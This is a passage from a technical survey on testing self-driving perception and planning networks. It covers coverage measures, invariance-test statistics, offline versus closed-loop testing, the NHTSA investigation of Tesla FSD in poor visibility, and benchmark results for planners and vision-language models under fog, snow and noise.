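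More refined coverage measures do not by themselves answer Yan and colleagues, who also found weak correlations for k-multisection, boundary and top-k coverage. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) defends coverage more directly and reports some positive results. It finds that measures based on a network's structure complement other measures, such as how much an input differs from the training data. This supports using coverage alongside other measures, which is a weaker claim than the original one.

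The dispute is still open. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) again starts from the comparison with code, where covering more statements makes a tester more likely to find a problem. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) critically review a newer measure based on whole layers and the distribution of their outputs.

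Most of the evidence on both sides concerns small images and pixel attacks. For a team testing a steering model in fog or rain, coverage is at best a rough warning that the seed images are too similar, and results from random sampling are much easier to interpret. A team that still wants to use coverage can check whether it helps by choosing the same number of images with coverage guidance and at random, then comparing how many distinct faults each method finds.

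### Changed answers that accuracy hides

Once the team has its results, it has to decide what to count. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 clear images right, and 880 of the same images right after the team adds rain.

| | Right in rain | Wrong in rain |
|---|---|---|
| Right in clear weather | 840 | 60 |
| Wrong in clear weather | 40 | 60 |

Accuracy falls by only 2 percentage points, but 60 answers change from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right, so at least 100 answers change. The total could be as high as 160, because the classifier may also give a different wrong answer on the 60 images it gets wrong both times.

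The two accuracy figures alone would not show how many images switched between right and wrong. With 900 right before the rain and 880 after, the number could be anywhere from 20 to 220. It would be 20 if the rain caused 20 new errors and corrected none. The maximum of 220 would require the classifier to get right all 100 images it first got wrong and fail on 120 others.

The change in accuracy is also statistically less certain than the share of images that switched between right and wrong. If the images are independent, the 95% interval for the 2-point fall runs from almost 0 to 4 points, which is only weak evidence that rain made the classifier less accurate. The interval for the share that switched is 8.3% to 12.0%, so rain clearly affects the classifier's answers.

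A model can have a low violation rate and still drive badly. A model with a constant output passes every invariance test, and one whose outputs vary too little can pass nearly all of them. If a steering network's angles were all divided by ten, a change of 12 degrees between a clear and a foggy frame would become 1.2 degrees, which is below most tolerances. Nearly all the violations would disappear, but the car would turn too little to follow a bend. Before comparing the violation rates of two steering networks, a team should check that both turn the wheel about as much as a human driver does, and report their errors on unaltered frames next to the violation rates.

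The choice of denominator also matters. In the rain example, 60 of the 900 answers that were right in clear weather became wrong, a rate of 6.7%. Those 60 were 6% of all images, and at least 10% of all answers changed. All three figures are correct, but the 6.7% is the most useful for someone who wants to know how rain affects a model that was working.

### Average and worst case over a range

Most transformations come in several strengths, so each seed produces several follow-up images. Write $v(x, t) = 1$ if seed $x$ violates the relation under setting $t$, and 0 if it does not. With $N$ seeds and $K$ settings, a team can report three different rates:

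$$\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{x}\sum_{t} v(x,t) \;\le\; \max_t \frac{1}{N}\sum_x v(x,t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \max_t v(x,t).$$

The left-hand rate is the average over all follow-up images, the middle rate is the rate at the single worst setting, and the right-hand rate is the share of seeds that fail at at least one setting. Suppose a team tests 100 seeds at 10 camera angles and finds 50 violations among the 1,000 images.

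| Where the 50 violations are | Average | Worst setting | Seeds with any failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seeds fail at all 10 angles | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 50 seeds fail at the same angle | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 50 seeds fail once each, 5 at each angle | 5% | 5% | 50% |

The average violation rate is 5% in every row, but the faults differ. In the top row, the network has trouble with five stretches of road at every camera angle. In the middle row, it fails badly at one angle, and a car could be stuck at that angle for a whole drive if its camera slips on its mount. In the bottom row, the failures are scattered, and for half the frames some small change of angle can cause an error.

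The gap between the average and worst case can be large. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues rotated and shifted photographs by small amounts in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2019). Image classifiers lost some accuracy when the rotation and shift were random, and far more when the researchers chose the worst combination for each photograph. Grid search found worse cases than gradient-based search did. The size of the gap is specific to those classifiers, so a team has to measure it for its own model.

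The share of seeds with at least one failure also grows with the number of settings tried. If every follow-up image had an independent 5% chance of a violation, 40% of seeds would fail at least once in 10 settings and 92% in 50. Two teams can compare this figure only if they tried the same settings.

### Many images, few independent tests

Ten follow-up images from one seed are not ten independent tests. If the network struggles with a bend in clear weather, it will probably struggle with most altered copies of it. A standard correction divides the number of images by

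$$1 + (m - 1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of follow-up images per seed and $\rho$ is the correlation between violations from the same seed. With 100 seeds, 70 changes to each and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 21.7, and 7,000 images carry about as much information as 323 independent ones. If $\rho$ were 1, they would be worth only 100. More seeds therefore improve the estimate much faster than more changes to the same seeds.

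Neighbouring video frames show nearly the same road, so they are not independent test inputs. For example, a test might use 5,000 frames from ten drives of equal length, with a violation rate of 1% on nine drives and 31% on the tenth, which includes a long shaded bend. The overall rate is 4%. Treating the frames as independent gives a 95% interval of 3.5% to 4.6%, while treating each drive as one observation gives an interval from zero to almost 11%. The wider interval is the appropriate one for the average rate over many drives of this kind, because that average depends mostly on how many of them include such a bend. The rate on a single eleventh drive could still fall far outside it, as the tenth drive's did. The simplest safeguard is to calculate a rate for each drive and look at how much the rates differ.

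Some software also gives different answers when it runs twice on the same input, as some of the LiDAR detectors tested by Pham and colleagues did. A team can measure this by running the unaltered seeds a second time and counting "violations" between the two runs. Let that control rate be $r$ and the rate with the transformation be $v$. If the noise acts independently of the transformation and never hides a real violation, the transformation alone accounts for a rate of

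$$q = \frac{v - r}{1 - r}.$$

With $v$ at 12% and $r$ at 3%, $q$ is about 9.3%. If $v$ and $r$ are equal, the experiment has found no effect of the transformation, even if it lists many violations. The control rate $r$ is still worth reporting, because a detector that loses a pedestrian when run again on the same data is faulty even without the transformation.

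## From a changed prediction to a driving failure

DeepXplore, DeepTest and DeepRoad all counted wrong or changed outputs on recorded images. In a moving car, each steering angle changes where the camera will be for the next frame, so the effect of an error depends on what the network does afterwards. Tests on recorded data, called offline tests, cannot measure this effect because a human was steering when the data was recorded. In a closed-loop test, the network drives in a simulator or on a track, and its outputs determine which images it receives next.

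### A single error and a steady bias

Take a car with a wheelbase $L$ of 2.8 metres, travelling along a straight road at a speed $v$ of 15 metres per second (54 km/h). Its network chooses a steering angle ten times a second. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 1.9 metres, so a centred car has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. Write $\delta$ for the error in the front-wheel angle, $\psi$ for the heading error (the angle between the car and the lane) and $y$ for the car's distance from the lane centre. For small angles in radians,

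$$\frac{d\psi}{dt} = \frac{v\,\delta}{L}, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = v\,\psi.$$

A steering error turns the car, and the wrong heading then carries it sideways.

Suppose the network steers 2 degrees too far left on one frame. A tenth of a second later, the car points 1.1 degrees left but has moved only 1.4 centimetres sideways. If the network responds to the new view by steering 2 degrees right, the car is soon straight again, less than 3 centimetres from the lane centre. If it instead steers straight ahead, as the human driver did at that point in the recording, the car keeps pointing left, drifts 28 centimetres a second and starts to leave the lane after about 3 seconds.

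These two networks get the same result in an offline test. The recorded car pointed along the lane the whole time, so on the recorded frames both networks make one mistake and then steer straight.

A small steering error that persists can be worse than a brief large one. By the earlier formula for sideways drift, a car whose network always steers 0.2 degrees too far left and never corrects its position starts to leave the lane after 2.4 seconds. This error is a tenth the size of the earlier one and well below any tolerance in the driving studies.

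Most steering networks do correct their position to some extent. A simple model of this is

$$\delta = b - k_y\,y - k_\psi\,\psi,$$

where $b$ is the bias, $k_y$ is how strongly the network steers back when the car is off centre, and $k_\psi$ is how strongly it steers back when the car points the wrong way. If the car settles, it drives parallel to the lane with $\delta = 0$, at an offset of $y = b/k_y$. With a correction of 1 degree per metre, a bias of 0.2 degrees puts the car 20 centimetres off centre, which is harmless. A bias of 1 degree puts it a full metre off, over the lane marking. A network that corrected by 3 degrees per metre would keep the same 1-degree bias to 33 centimetres.

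If the steering does not respond to heading ($k_\psi = 0$), the car never settles and swings between the lane centre and twice the offset $b/k_y$. A bias of 0.5 degrees would then take it a metre off centre about every five seconds, although its average offset would be half a metre.

These formulas leave out steering delays and tyre slip, but they show how a transformation can cause a failure without a violation. Suppose fog does not change a network's output on centred frames but weakens its steering correction from 1 degree per metre off centre to 0.2. A steering bias of 0.2 degrees that was harmless without fog now moves the car a metre off centre. An invariance test on recorded frames would miss this fault, because a human driver kept the car near the centre of the lane during recording. Adding fog to a view shifted sideways would reveal it only if the relation required a minimum correction,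 since the weakened correction is still in the right direction.

Average error hides the same difference. If one network's predictions are always 1 degree too far left and another's alternate between 1 degree too far left and 1 degree too far right, both networks have a mean squared error of 1 square degree. Without any correction, the first network's car moves 70 centimetres sideways in the first second, while the other car moves 7 centimetres.

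### Studies that ran both kinds of test

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) compared offline and online testing on Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, three steering networks from the Udacity competition. They described each scenario by 32 attributes of the road, vehicles, weather and surroundings, and built it in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator.

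For the offline tests, the simulator produced sequences of images and calculated the correct steering angle for each image from the path of the road. The researchers averaged a network's errors over a whole sequence. For the closed-loop tests, the network steered the simulated car while the researchers checked whether it broke a safety requirement. They ran more than 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours of simulation.

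The offline test results often differed from the results when the network drove. Every large prediction error in the offline tests corresponded to a severe safety violation during driving, but many drives ended in a safety violation even though the offline test had found no large error. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating over time, which offline tests don't account for.

The threshold between small and large errors partly determines how one-sided this result looks. A stricter threshold would count more scenarios as offline failures, and the car might have stayed safe in some of them. Still, the finding that a network can pass offline testing and then leave its lane is consistent with the arithmetic above.

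Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions in which the two tests nearly always agree, so that a team could save time by skipping the closed-loop test. They found no condition that predicted agreement with a probability above 71%. Even at 71%, the offline result would be wrong about the drive in 29 of every 100 scenarios.

A simulator may also misrepresent a real car. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) examined this in *Mind the Gap!* using the Donkey Car, a one-sixteenth-scale radio-controlled car with a matching simulator. They tested three lane-keeping networks (DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch) on a closed track without traffic and gave the simulated camera the same settings as the real one.

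In ordinary driving, the steering angles in the simulator and on the real track were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars' paths were not. Comparing only steering angles would have missed this difference. A plausible reason for it is that grip, motors and delays differ slightly between the simulator and the real track, and the effects build up as the car moves.

Stocco and colleagues then studied failures in 642 simulations with corrupted images and adversarial examples. Corruptions caused more failures, and more severe ones, on the physical car than in the simulator. Adversarial examples had the opposite result, and those that worked in the simulator often had less effect on the physical car. Simulation may therefore underestimate how many failures blur or noise would cause on a physical car and overestimate how many adversarial examples would cause.

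In the physical tests, the small car had no sensor for its position in the lane, so the researchers estimated it. They used CycleGAN, an image-translation network, to make simulator images look real, and trained another network to estimate the car's position from these images. They then applied this second network to the real camera's frames. They counted the car as off the road when its estimated offset exceeded 2.22, on a scale where the lane borders are at 2 on either side. An error in the estimate could therefore create a false failure or hide a real one, although the researchers compared the estimates with positions that people had determined. The results also come from a toy-sized vehicle at low speed.

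### Where the two studies disagree

Stocco and colleagues call offline test failures "hardly representative" of vehicle failures. This seems to contradict Ul Haq and colleagues, who found that every large offline error came with a severe violation on the road.

Much of the conflict comes from what each team means by an error. Stocco and colleagues consider errors on individual images, while Ul Haq and colleagues averaged errors over a sequence. An isolated mistake hardly affects such an average, since a 20-degree error on one frame in 100 raises the mean absolute error by only 0.2 degrees. A large average usually means the network was wrong for much of the sequence, and a car steered by such a network is likely to leave its lane.

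In an invariance test, how long a change in output lasts matters at least as much as its size. If fog changes a network's output by 8 degrees on one frame and hardly at all on its neighbours, the violation is weak evidence of dangerous driving. A shift of 3 degrees in the same direction for fifty frames in a row is much stronger evidence, even though a tolerance of 5 degrees would accept every frame. A tester can look for such runs by averaging the signed change over a second or two of recorded data, so that changes in opposite directions cancel.

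The two studies also reach different conclusions about whether one kind of test can reduce the need for another. Ul Haq and colleagues could not use offline results to avoid simulations, but Stocco and colleagues halved the number of physical tests they needed by choosing them according to each network's uncertainty in the simulator. They measured this uncertainty by running the network several times on the same image with dropout switched on and taking the spread of the steering angles. The two results are compatible because a simulation includes the feedback that recorded frames lack.

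An offline violation is therefore best treated as a reason to run a drive. Skipping the drive because the model passed offline is the more dangerous mistake.

### Stating a relation for a whole drive

Once a network is driving the car, a tester cannot compare its outputs frame by frame. After the first difference in steering angle, the car in fog and the car in clear air are in slightly different places and should steer differently. The tester has to define the relation between whole drives instead.

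Suppose a car follows the same route twice, first in clear weather (scenario $s$) and then in fog (scenario $s'$). Let $y_s(d)$ be its offset from the lane centre after $d$ metres of the route, and let $C(s)$ be the set of collisions in the drive. A reasonable relation is

$$\max_d\,\bigl|y_{s'}(d) - y_s(d)\bigr| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad C(s') \subseteq C(s).$$

The car should follow a similar path and have no new collisions. The tolerance is now a distance, such as 30 centimetres, which a tester can justify from the width of the lane.

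The comparison uses distance along the road rather than time because a car should slow down in fog. After ten seconds, a car at 15 metres per second has covered 150 metres and a car at 10 metres per second has covered 100. Comparing their positions by time would show a 50-metre difference even if both cars drove faultlessly.

Slowing down also changes the traffic that the car meets. The faster car reaches a crossing 60 metres ahead after four seconds and the slower one after six, when a pedestrian may be stepping out. A good driver avoids the pedestrian in both cases, so the collision condition still makes sense, but the path condition may not, because the car might have to swerve in only one of the drives. A tester can either start with empty roads or apply the path condition only to stretches where the two cars meet the same obstacles.

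In closed-loop testing, a collision is usually a sign of failure without any comparison. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* that metamorphic relations can also reveal unsafe behaviour that has not yet caused an accident. A car that speeds up in fog on an empty road is driving wrongly even though it hits nothing.

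The tool CoCoMagic searches for drives on which an update has changed a system's behaviour. Its developers ran it on Interfuser, an end-to-end driving system, in the CARLA simulator. A scenario consists of the tested car, its route, conditions such as weather and brightness, fixed objects, and moving road users. A perturbation is a series of changes to that scenario, such as thicker fog and an added pedestrian. All the changes must have the same expected effect, for example that the car slows down, so that the tool can check the combined result against one relation.

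For each scenario and perturbation, CoCoMagic runs the original and the changed scenario with both the old and the new software. It then measures how far each version violates the relation and searches for the largest difference between them. Suppose the relation requires the car to drive more slowly in fog. The old version drives at 14 metres per second without fog and 10 with it, so it does not violate the relation. The new version drives at 14 without fog and 15 with it, violating the relation by at least 1 metre per second. CoCoMagic would keep this case because the update made the car's response to fog worse.

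If both versions speed up by the same amount, the difference is zero, which gives the search no basis for keeping the case. CoCoMagic shares this weakness with DeepXplore. It suits a team that wants to know whether an update has done harm. To find out whether the car handles fog at all, it is better to measure each version's violations separately. CoCoMEGA, an earlier tool from the same group, does that for a single version.

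The search alternates between improving a population of scenarios and improving a population of perturbations, and scores each member by how well it works with members of the other population. It starts with scenarios from earlier runs of the system and penalises new ones that differ too much from them. This keeps the drives plausible but makes the search less likely to reach conditions the system has never met. A rule-learning method then looks for combinations of conditions under which the versions differ, which gives developers a place to start looking for the cause. Yousefizadeh and colleagues report that CoCoMagic found more distinct and severe differences than simpler search methods did.

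Closed-loop tests take much longer than offline ones. In the study by Ul Haq and colleagues, a scenario took about half an hour on average. Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 pairs of drives violates a relation requires about 3,000 pairs without a violation. At half an hour per drive, those 6,000 drives would take 125 days on one computer. Testers also need to repeat the unchanged scenarios, because small timing differences in a simulator can grow into different paths even when the weather stays the same.

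### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

On the road, the closest public evidence comes from an investigation by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). This driver-assistance system steers and brakes but requires a person to supervise it, and it relies entirely on cameras to see the road.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles on 17 October 2024. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, a Tesla killed a pedestrian, and another caused a reported injury.

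The fatal crash happened in Arizona on 28 November 2023. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026), a Model Y with FSD engaged hit 71-year-old Johna Story, who had left her car to help direct traffic after an earlier accident in sun glare. Tesla and her family later settled a lawsuit on undisclosed terms.

By 18 March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation that day, focuses on software that Tesla calls degradation detection. It is meant to recognise when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each,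 FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began work on an update to the detection system in June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of such crashes.

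NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that comes before it can seek a recall. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that the agency was examining six more crashes for a possible connection. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash on 13 October 2026, treats the analysis as active and puts the number of vehicles at an estimated 3,203,754.

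In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. The agency asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It asked how long the system takes to recognize an obscured stretch of road after it appears, and then to alert the driver. It also asked about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed its chime.

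These intervals matter because a late warning is of little use. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before braking. Braking firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs another 64 metres to stop. To avoid a stationary object, the driver needs the alert at least 109 metres before reaching it, or 3.6 seconds away at that speed.

### Driverless taxis

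A driverless taxi cannot hand control to a person in the driving seat, so it must handle poor visibility itself or stop somewhere safe. Public accounts of driverless taxis' failures are hard to connect to light or weather. *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*, a Swedish news report from Dagens PS, describes a post in which Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said small animals on dark roads are particularly difficult for camera-based cars. He wrote it after taxis run by Waymo, a competitor, had injured or killed pets in several cases. His remark is relevant to Tesla's cameras, but it is not evidence that darkness caused the collisions involving Waymo's cars, which use different sensors.

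Service pauses are even harder to interpret. If a company suspends its taxis in dense fog, they will have no crashes in those conditions, however badly the software would have driven. The pause may mean the company has measured a weakness, or only that it has not tested the cars enough in fog to rely on them. In either case, the pause puts dense fog outside the operational design domain. The relation to test is then whether the car recognises the fog and stops in time, including when the fog arrives mid-trip.

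### What crash records can confirm about invariance tests

NHTSA's findings suggest that poor visibility is a problem for more than small research networks. A production system on public roads failed to detect vehicles when glare or airborne particles impaired its cameras. Tian and colleagues looked for the same general kind of weakness with artificial fog.

The findings do not confirm any particular violation rate, or even that a violation occurred. A crash has no second run to compare it with, so the crash alone cannot show whether the same car would have braked for the same person in clear air. For example, the Digital Trends article describes a crash on 13 October 2026 in which a Tesla hit a parked patrol car just before midnight. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played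 a part.

NHTSA alleges a failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver, which is also different from a broken steering invariance. When glare hides the road completely, the correct output changes from "keep driving" to "warn the driver". A suitable set of relations would first require that adding glare must not remove the vehicle ahead from the system's list of detected objects while a person looking at the camera image can still see it. It would also require that once the glare is strong enough to trigger an alert, making it stronger must not switch the alert off.

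The investigation also covers only some of the conditions in the earlier studies. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle "cannot clear", and notes that wipers may deal with general rain and headlights with darkness. The nine crashes are therefore evidence mainly about glare, fog and dust, and say little about the rain studied by Tian and colleagues or the darkened roads studied by Pei and colleagues.

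Calculating a rate from the nine crashes would also require knowing how many miles Teslas drove with FSD in poor visibility. Nine crashes over 10 million such miles would be one per 1.1 million miles, while nine over a billion would be one per 111 million. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but total mileage does not show how much of it was in fog or glare. The number of crashes also depends on the people supervising the cars, because a system error is not counted if an attentive driver brakes in time.

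Outsiders can check little of this. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the case were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) used federal records, which also contained redactions, to report further deaths. Such crashes cannot be evidence for or against an invariance test unless the visibility conditions and the system's outputs are known.

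The video and vehicle logs that NHTSA has requested could support a much better test. An engineer could rebuild the approach to a crash in a simulator and run the same software many times with the glare and many times without it. If the car braked in nearly all the drives without glare and few of the drives with it, the glare would be the likely cause. The result would apply only to that version of the software. Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD in November 2026, and Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) repeats the company's claim that it handles safety-critical cases 25 times better. Running both versions through the rebuilt crashes could show whether the claimed improvement extends to glare, fog and dust.

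## How current driving models fare and what training on transformed data changes

The steering networks that Tian and colleagues tested turn camera frames into a single steering angle. Newer end-to-end planners take images from several cameras, locate the surrounding traffic and plan the car's path for the next few seconds. Vision-language driving models can also answer questions about a scene or explain a plan. Researchers test these larger models with much the same image changes as in the early studies.

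### Planners in synthetic fog and snow

In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested six planners on nuScenes, a public collection of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore. They added random noise, fog, snow or extra brightness to the images, each at the strongest of five levels. They measured how far each plan was from the human driver's path and checked whether it would have hit a road user in the recording. The table gives the collision rates, averaged over 1, 2 and 3 seconds ahead. It omits one planner, SparseDrive, because the team scored its plans for unchanged images differently from those for foggy and snowy ones.

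| Planner | Unchanged | Noise | Fog | Snow | Extra brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 1.61% | 5.13% | 5.38% | 6.58% | 2.42% |
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.95% | 0.32% | 0.97% | 0.33% |
| DistillDrive | 0.07% | 0.31% | 0.12% | 0.44% | 0.12% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.08% | 0.29% | 0.12% | 0.40% | 0.20% |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.18% | 0.25% | 0.36% | 0.53% | 0.26% |

Snow multiplied the five models' collision rates by roughly 3 to 6. Fog did less harm to all five, although it still more than tripled the rate for ST-P3, the oldest. Some of the smaller differences come from very few collisions. The standard nuScenes validation set has about 6,000 frames, so if the team used all of them, UniAD's rise from 0.29% to 0.32% in fog is about two extra collisions.

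A model can collide more often even when its average distance from the human path barely changes. CoIRL-AD's average distance was 0.63 metres on unchanged images and 0.64 metres in snow, but its collision rate nearly tripled in snow. One possible reason is that the model continues at its current speed, which keeps it close to the human path in most frames but can cause a collision in the few where somebody is in the way.

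*GraphWorld*, a 2026 paper on a planner of the same name, reports collision rates on another altered version of nuScenes. The GraphWorld planner's rate was 0.08% on unchanged images and 0.16% to 0.17% in snow, rain and fog. SparseDrive's was 0.30% in snow and 0.36% in fog. Fang and colleagues found the opposite order for SparseDrive, with 0.49% in snow and only 0.12% in fog. The strength of the weather effects probably differed between the studies, and the scoring may have differed too. Neither result establishes whether fog is generally more dangerous to SparseDrive than snow.

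### Noise in closed-loop drives

A human drove the car in the nuScenes recordings, so a planner's errors could not build up. Fang and colleagues also had five models drive ten routes in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark, with and without strong input noise. The driving score, out of 100, combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions.

| Model | Driving score, unchanged | Driving score, noise | Routes with a collision, unchanged | Routes with a collision, noise |
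|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 55.3 | 38.7 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| TCP-traj | 54.6 | 52.1 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 82.6 | 40.6 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| TransFuser++ | 73.4 | 50.0 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| SimLingo | 89.0 | 68.6 | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The five models had collisions on 18 of 50 drives without noise and 33 of 50 with it. All five drove the same ten routes, so one difficult junction could account for several of the extra collisions. SparseDriveV2 had the second-highest score on unchanged images and nearly the lowest with noise, so how models rank in clear conditions is a poor guide to how they rank in bad ones.

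On NAVSIM, a benchmark that follows each plan for a short time without letting the other traffic react, the same noise lowered seven planners' scores by 1 to 13.5 points out of 100. DriveVLA-W0's score fell the least, from 87.1 to 86.1. It may handle noise well, or its plans may depend little on fine detail in the images, but these scores don't show which.

### Small average errors and many changed plans

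Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, tested Alpamayo R1, a driving model with 10 billion weights. It takes video from several cameras, writes a short explanation, and plans 64 points of the car's path over the next 6.4 seconds. They ran it on 1,996 recorded scenes, first unchanged and then with eight changes to the images. The average error is the mean distance between the planned points and the human driver's path.

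| Change | Average error | Explanation changed | Plan deviated by more than 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 m | – | – |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Brightness × 0.4 | 2.06 m | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Brightness × 1.6 | 2.06 m | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Light noise | 2.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Severe noise | 2.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |

Darkening the images raised the average error by only about 5 centimetres but changed more than half of the plans by over 5 metres, according to the last column. A changed plan can be closer to the human path or further from it, so many of the changes don't show up in the average error. A classifier's accuracy can likewise stay the same when its answers change.

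The 5-metre figure sounds worse than it is. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe such a deviation as enough to leave several lanes at highway speeds. But they define it as the norm of the difference between two whole trajectories,

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{64} \lVert p_i - p'_i \rVert^2},$$

where $p_i$ and $p'_i$ are the planned points for the unchanged and changed images. If all 64 points move by the same distance, $D = 5$ metres means that each moves $5/\sqrt{64} \approx 0.6$ metres. The paper's averages support this reading. The mean of $D$ over all pairs is about 10 metres, but two plans that each lie about 2 metres from the human path can be only about 4 metres apart on average. A shift of 0.6 metres may still matter in a narrow lane. It may also mean only that the car brakes slightly earlier.

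Some of the changed explanations may have little to do with what the model detects. Alpamayo R1 generates its words partly at random. The researchers reset the random seed before each run, so identical images give identical answers, but a tiny change in an image can still change one word and everything after it. Running the unchanged images with several seeds would show how often this happens. In separate runs, the average error under moderate noise was 1.97 metres, below the 2.01 for unchanged images, whereas the main runs gave 2.07. Differences of a few centimetres are therefore too small to rank fog, darkness and brightness by how much harm they do.

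### Answers that do not depend on the image

DriveBench tests vision-language models on questions about driving scenes, such as whether a particular car is turning. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) ran 12 models released in 2023 and 2024 on images with 15 kinds of corruption, including darkness, extra brightness, fog, snow, rain, water on the lens, blur, compression errors and missing cameras.

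Corrupting the images seemed to change most models' scores very little. On questions about how the car itself would behave, GPT-4o scored 45.4 on unchanged images and 44.3 on corrupted ones, averaged over all 15 kinds of corruption. People's scores fell from 69.5 to 54.1 on the same task.

Xie and colleagues then replaced the images with black ones. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about how objects in the scene are moving. Guessing would give about 33%, and people scored 93.3% with the original images.

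| Model | Original image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion weights) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-VL (7 billion weights) | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (72 billion weights) | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

Removing the image made almost no difference to the accuracy of the first four models. This is partly because the question includes the camera and the object's position in the frame, from which a model can often guess which way a vehicle is moving. A model can also guess correctly by choosing a common answer. In the dataset from which the team built DriveBench, about 79% of the answers about the car's own behaviour were "going straight". The team rebalanced the questions, but LLaVA-1.5 still answered "going ahead" under every kind of corruption.

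Write $f(x, q)$ for a model's answer to question $q$ about image $x$. If the model relies only on the question, there is some function $g$ with

$$f(x, q) = g(q) \quad\text{and so}\quad f(t(x), q) = f(x, q)$$

for every transformation $t$. Such a model passes every invariance test on the image, including tests with fog so thick that nobody could answer. This is an extreme case of excessive invariance, and the black image is a partner test that exposes it. A model that uses its cameras should give a different response when they show nothing, ideally that it cannot tell.

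A model's accuracy can be the same with and without an image even if its individual answers change. GPT-4o, for example, could have got different questions right each time. LLaVA-1.5's single repeated answer is more direct evidence that its answers stayed the same. Comparing answers question by question would show whether the other models' answers changed.

### Whether another sensor helps

A second sensor helps most when it fails at different times from the first. If a camera and a LiDAR each miss a pedestrian in 10% of frames, both miss the pedestrian in 1% of frames when their misses are independent, but could do so in as many as 10% when the same fog causes both failures. LiDAR supplies its own light, so darkness affects it much less than a camera, but fog scatters both laser pulses and daylight. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *ObsDriveBench* that radar copes better with bad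 weather but gives only a coarse outline of objects.

The software must also decide which sensor to rely on. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) points out that earlier fusion methods can mark a whole sensor or scene as unreliable, but cannot discard only the damaged part of an image. If mud covers one corner of a lens, such a system must either use the whole image, including the muddy corner, or lose all of it. The paper names Robo3D and RoboBEV as benchmarks for the robustness of three-dimensional perception, the task of locating objects around the car.

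TransFuser++ combines camera images with LiDAR, but it still collided on four more of the ten Bench2Drive routes when Fang and colleagues added noise. This result covers one model on very few routes. A fair test of sensor fusion would compare the same model with and without its LiDAR, and would alter the data from both sensors consistently. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) describes one way to alter both, by simulating rain, snow and fog at three strengths in camera images and LiDAR points.

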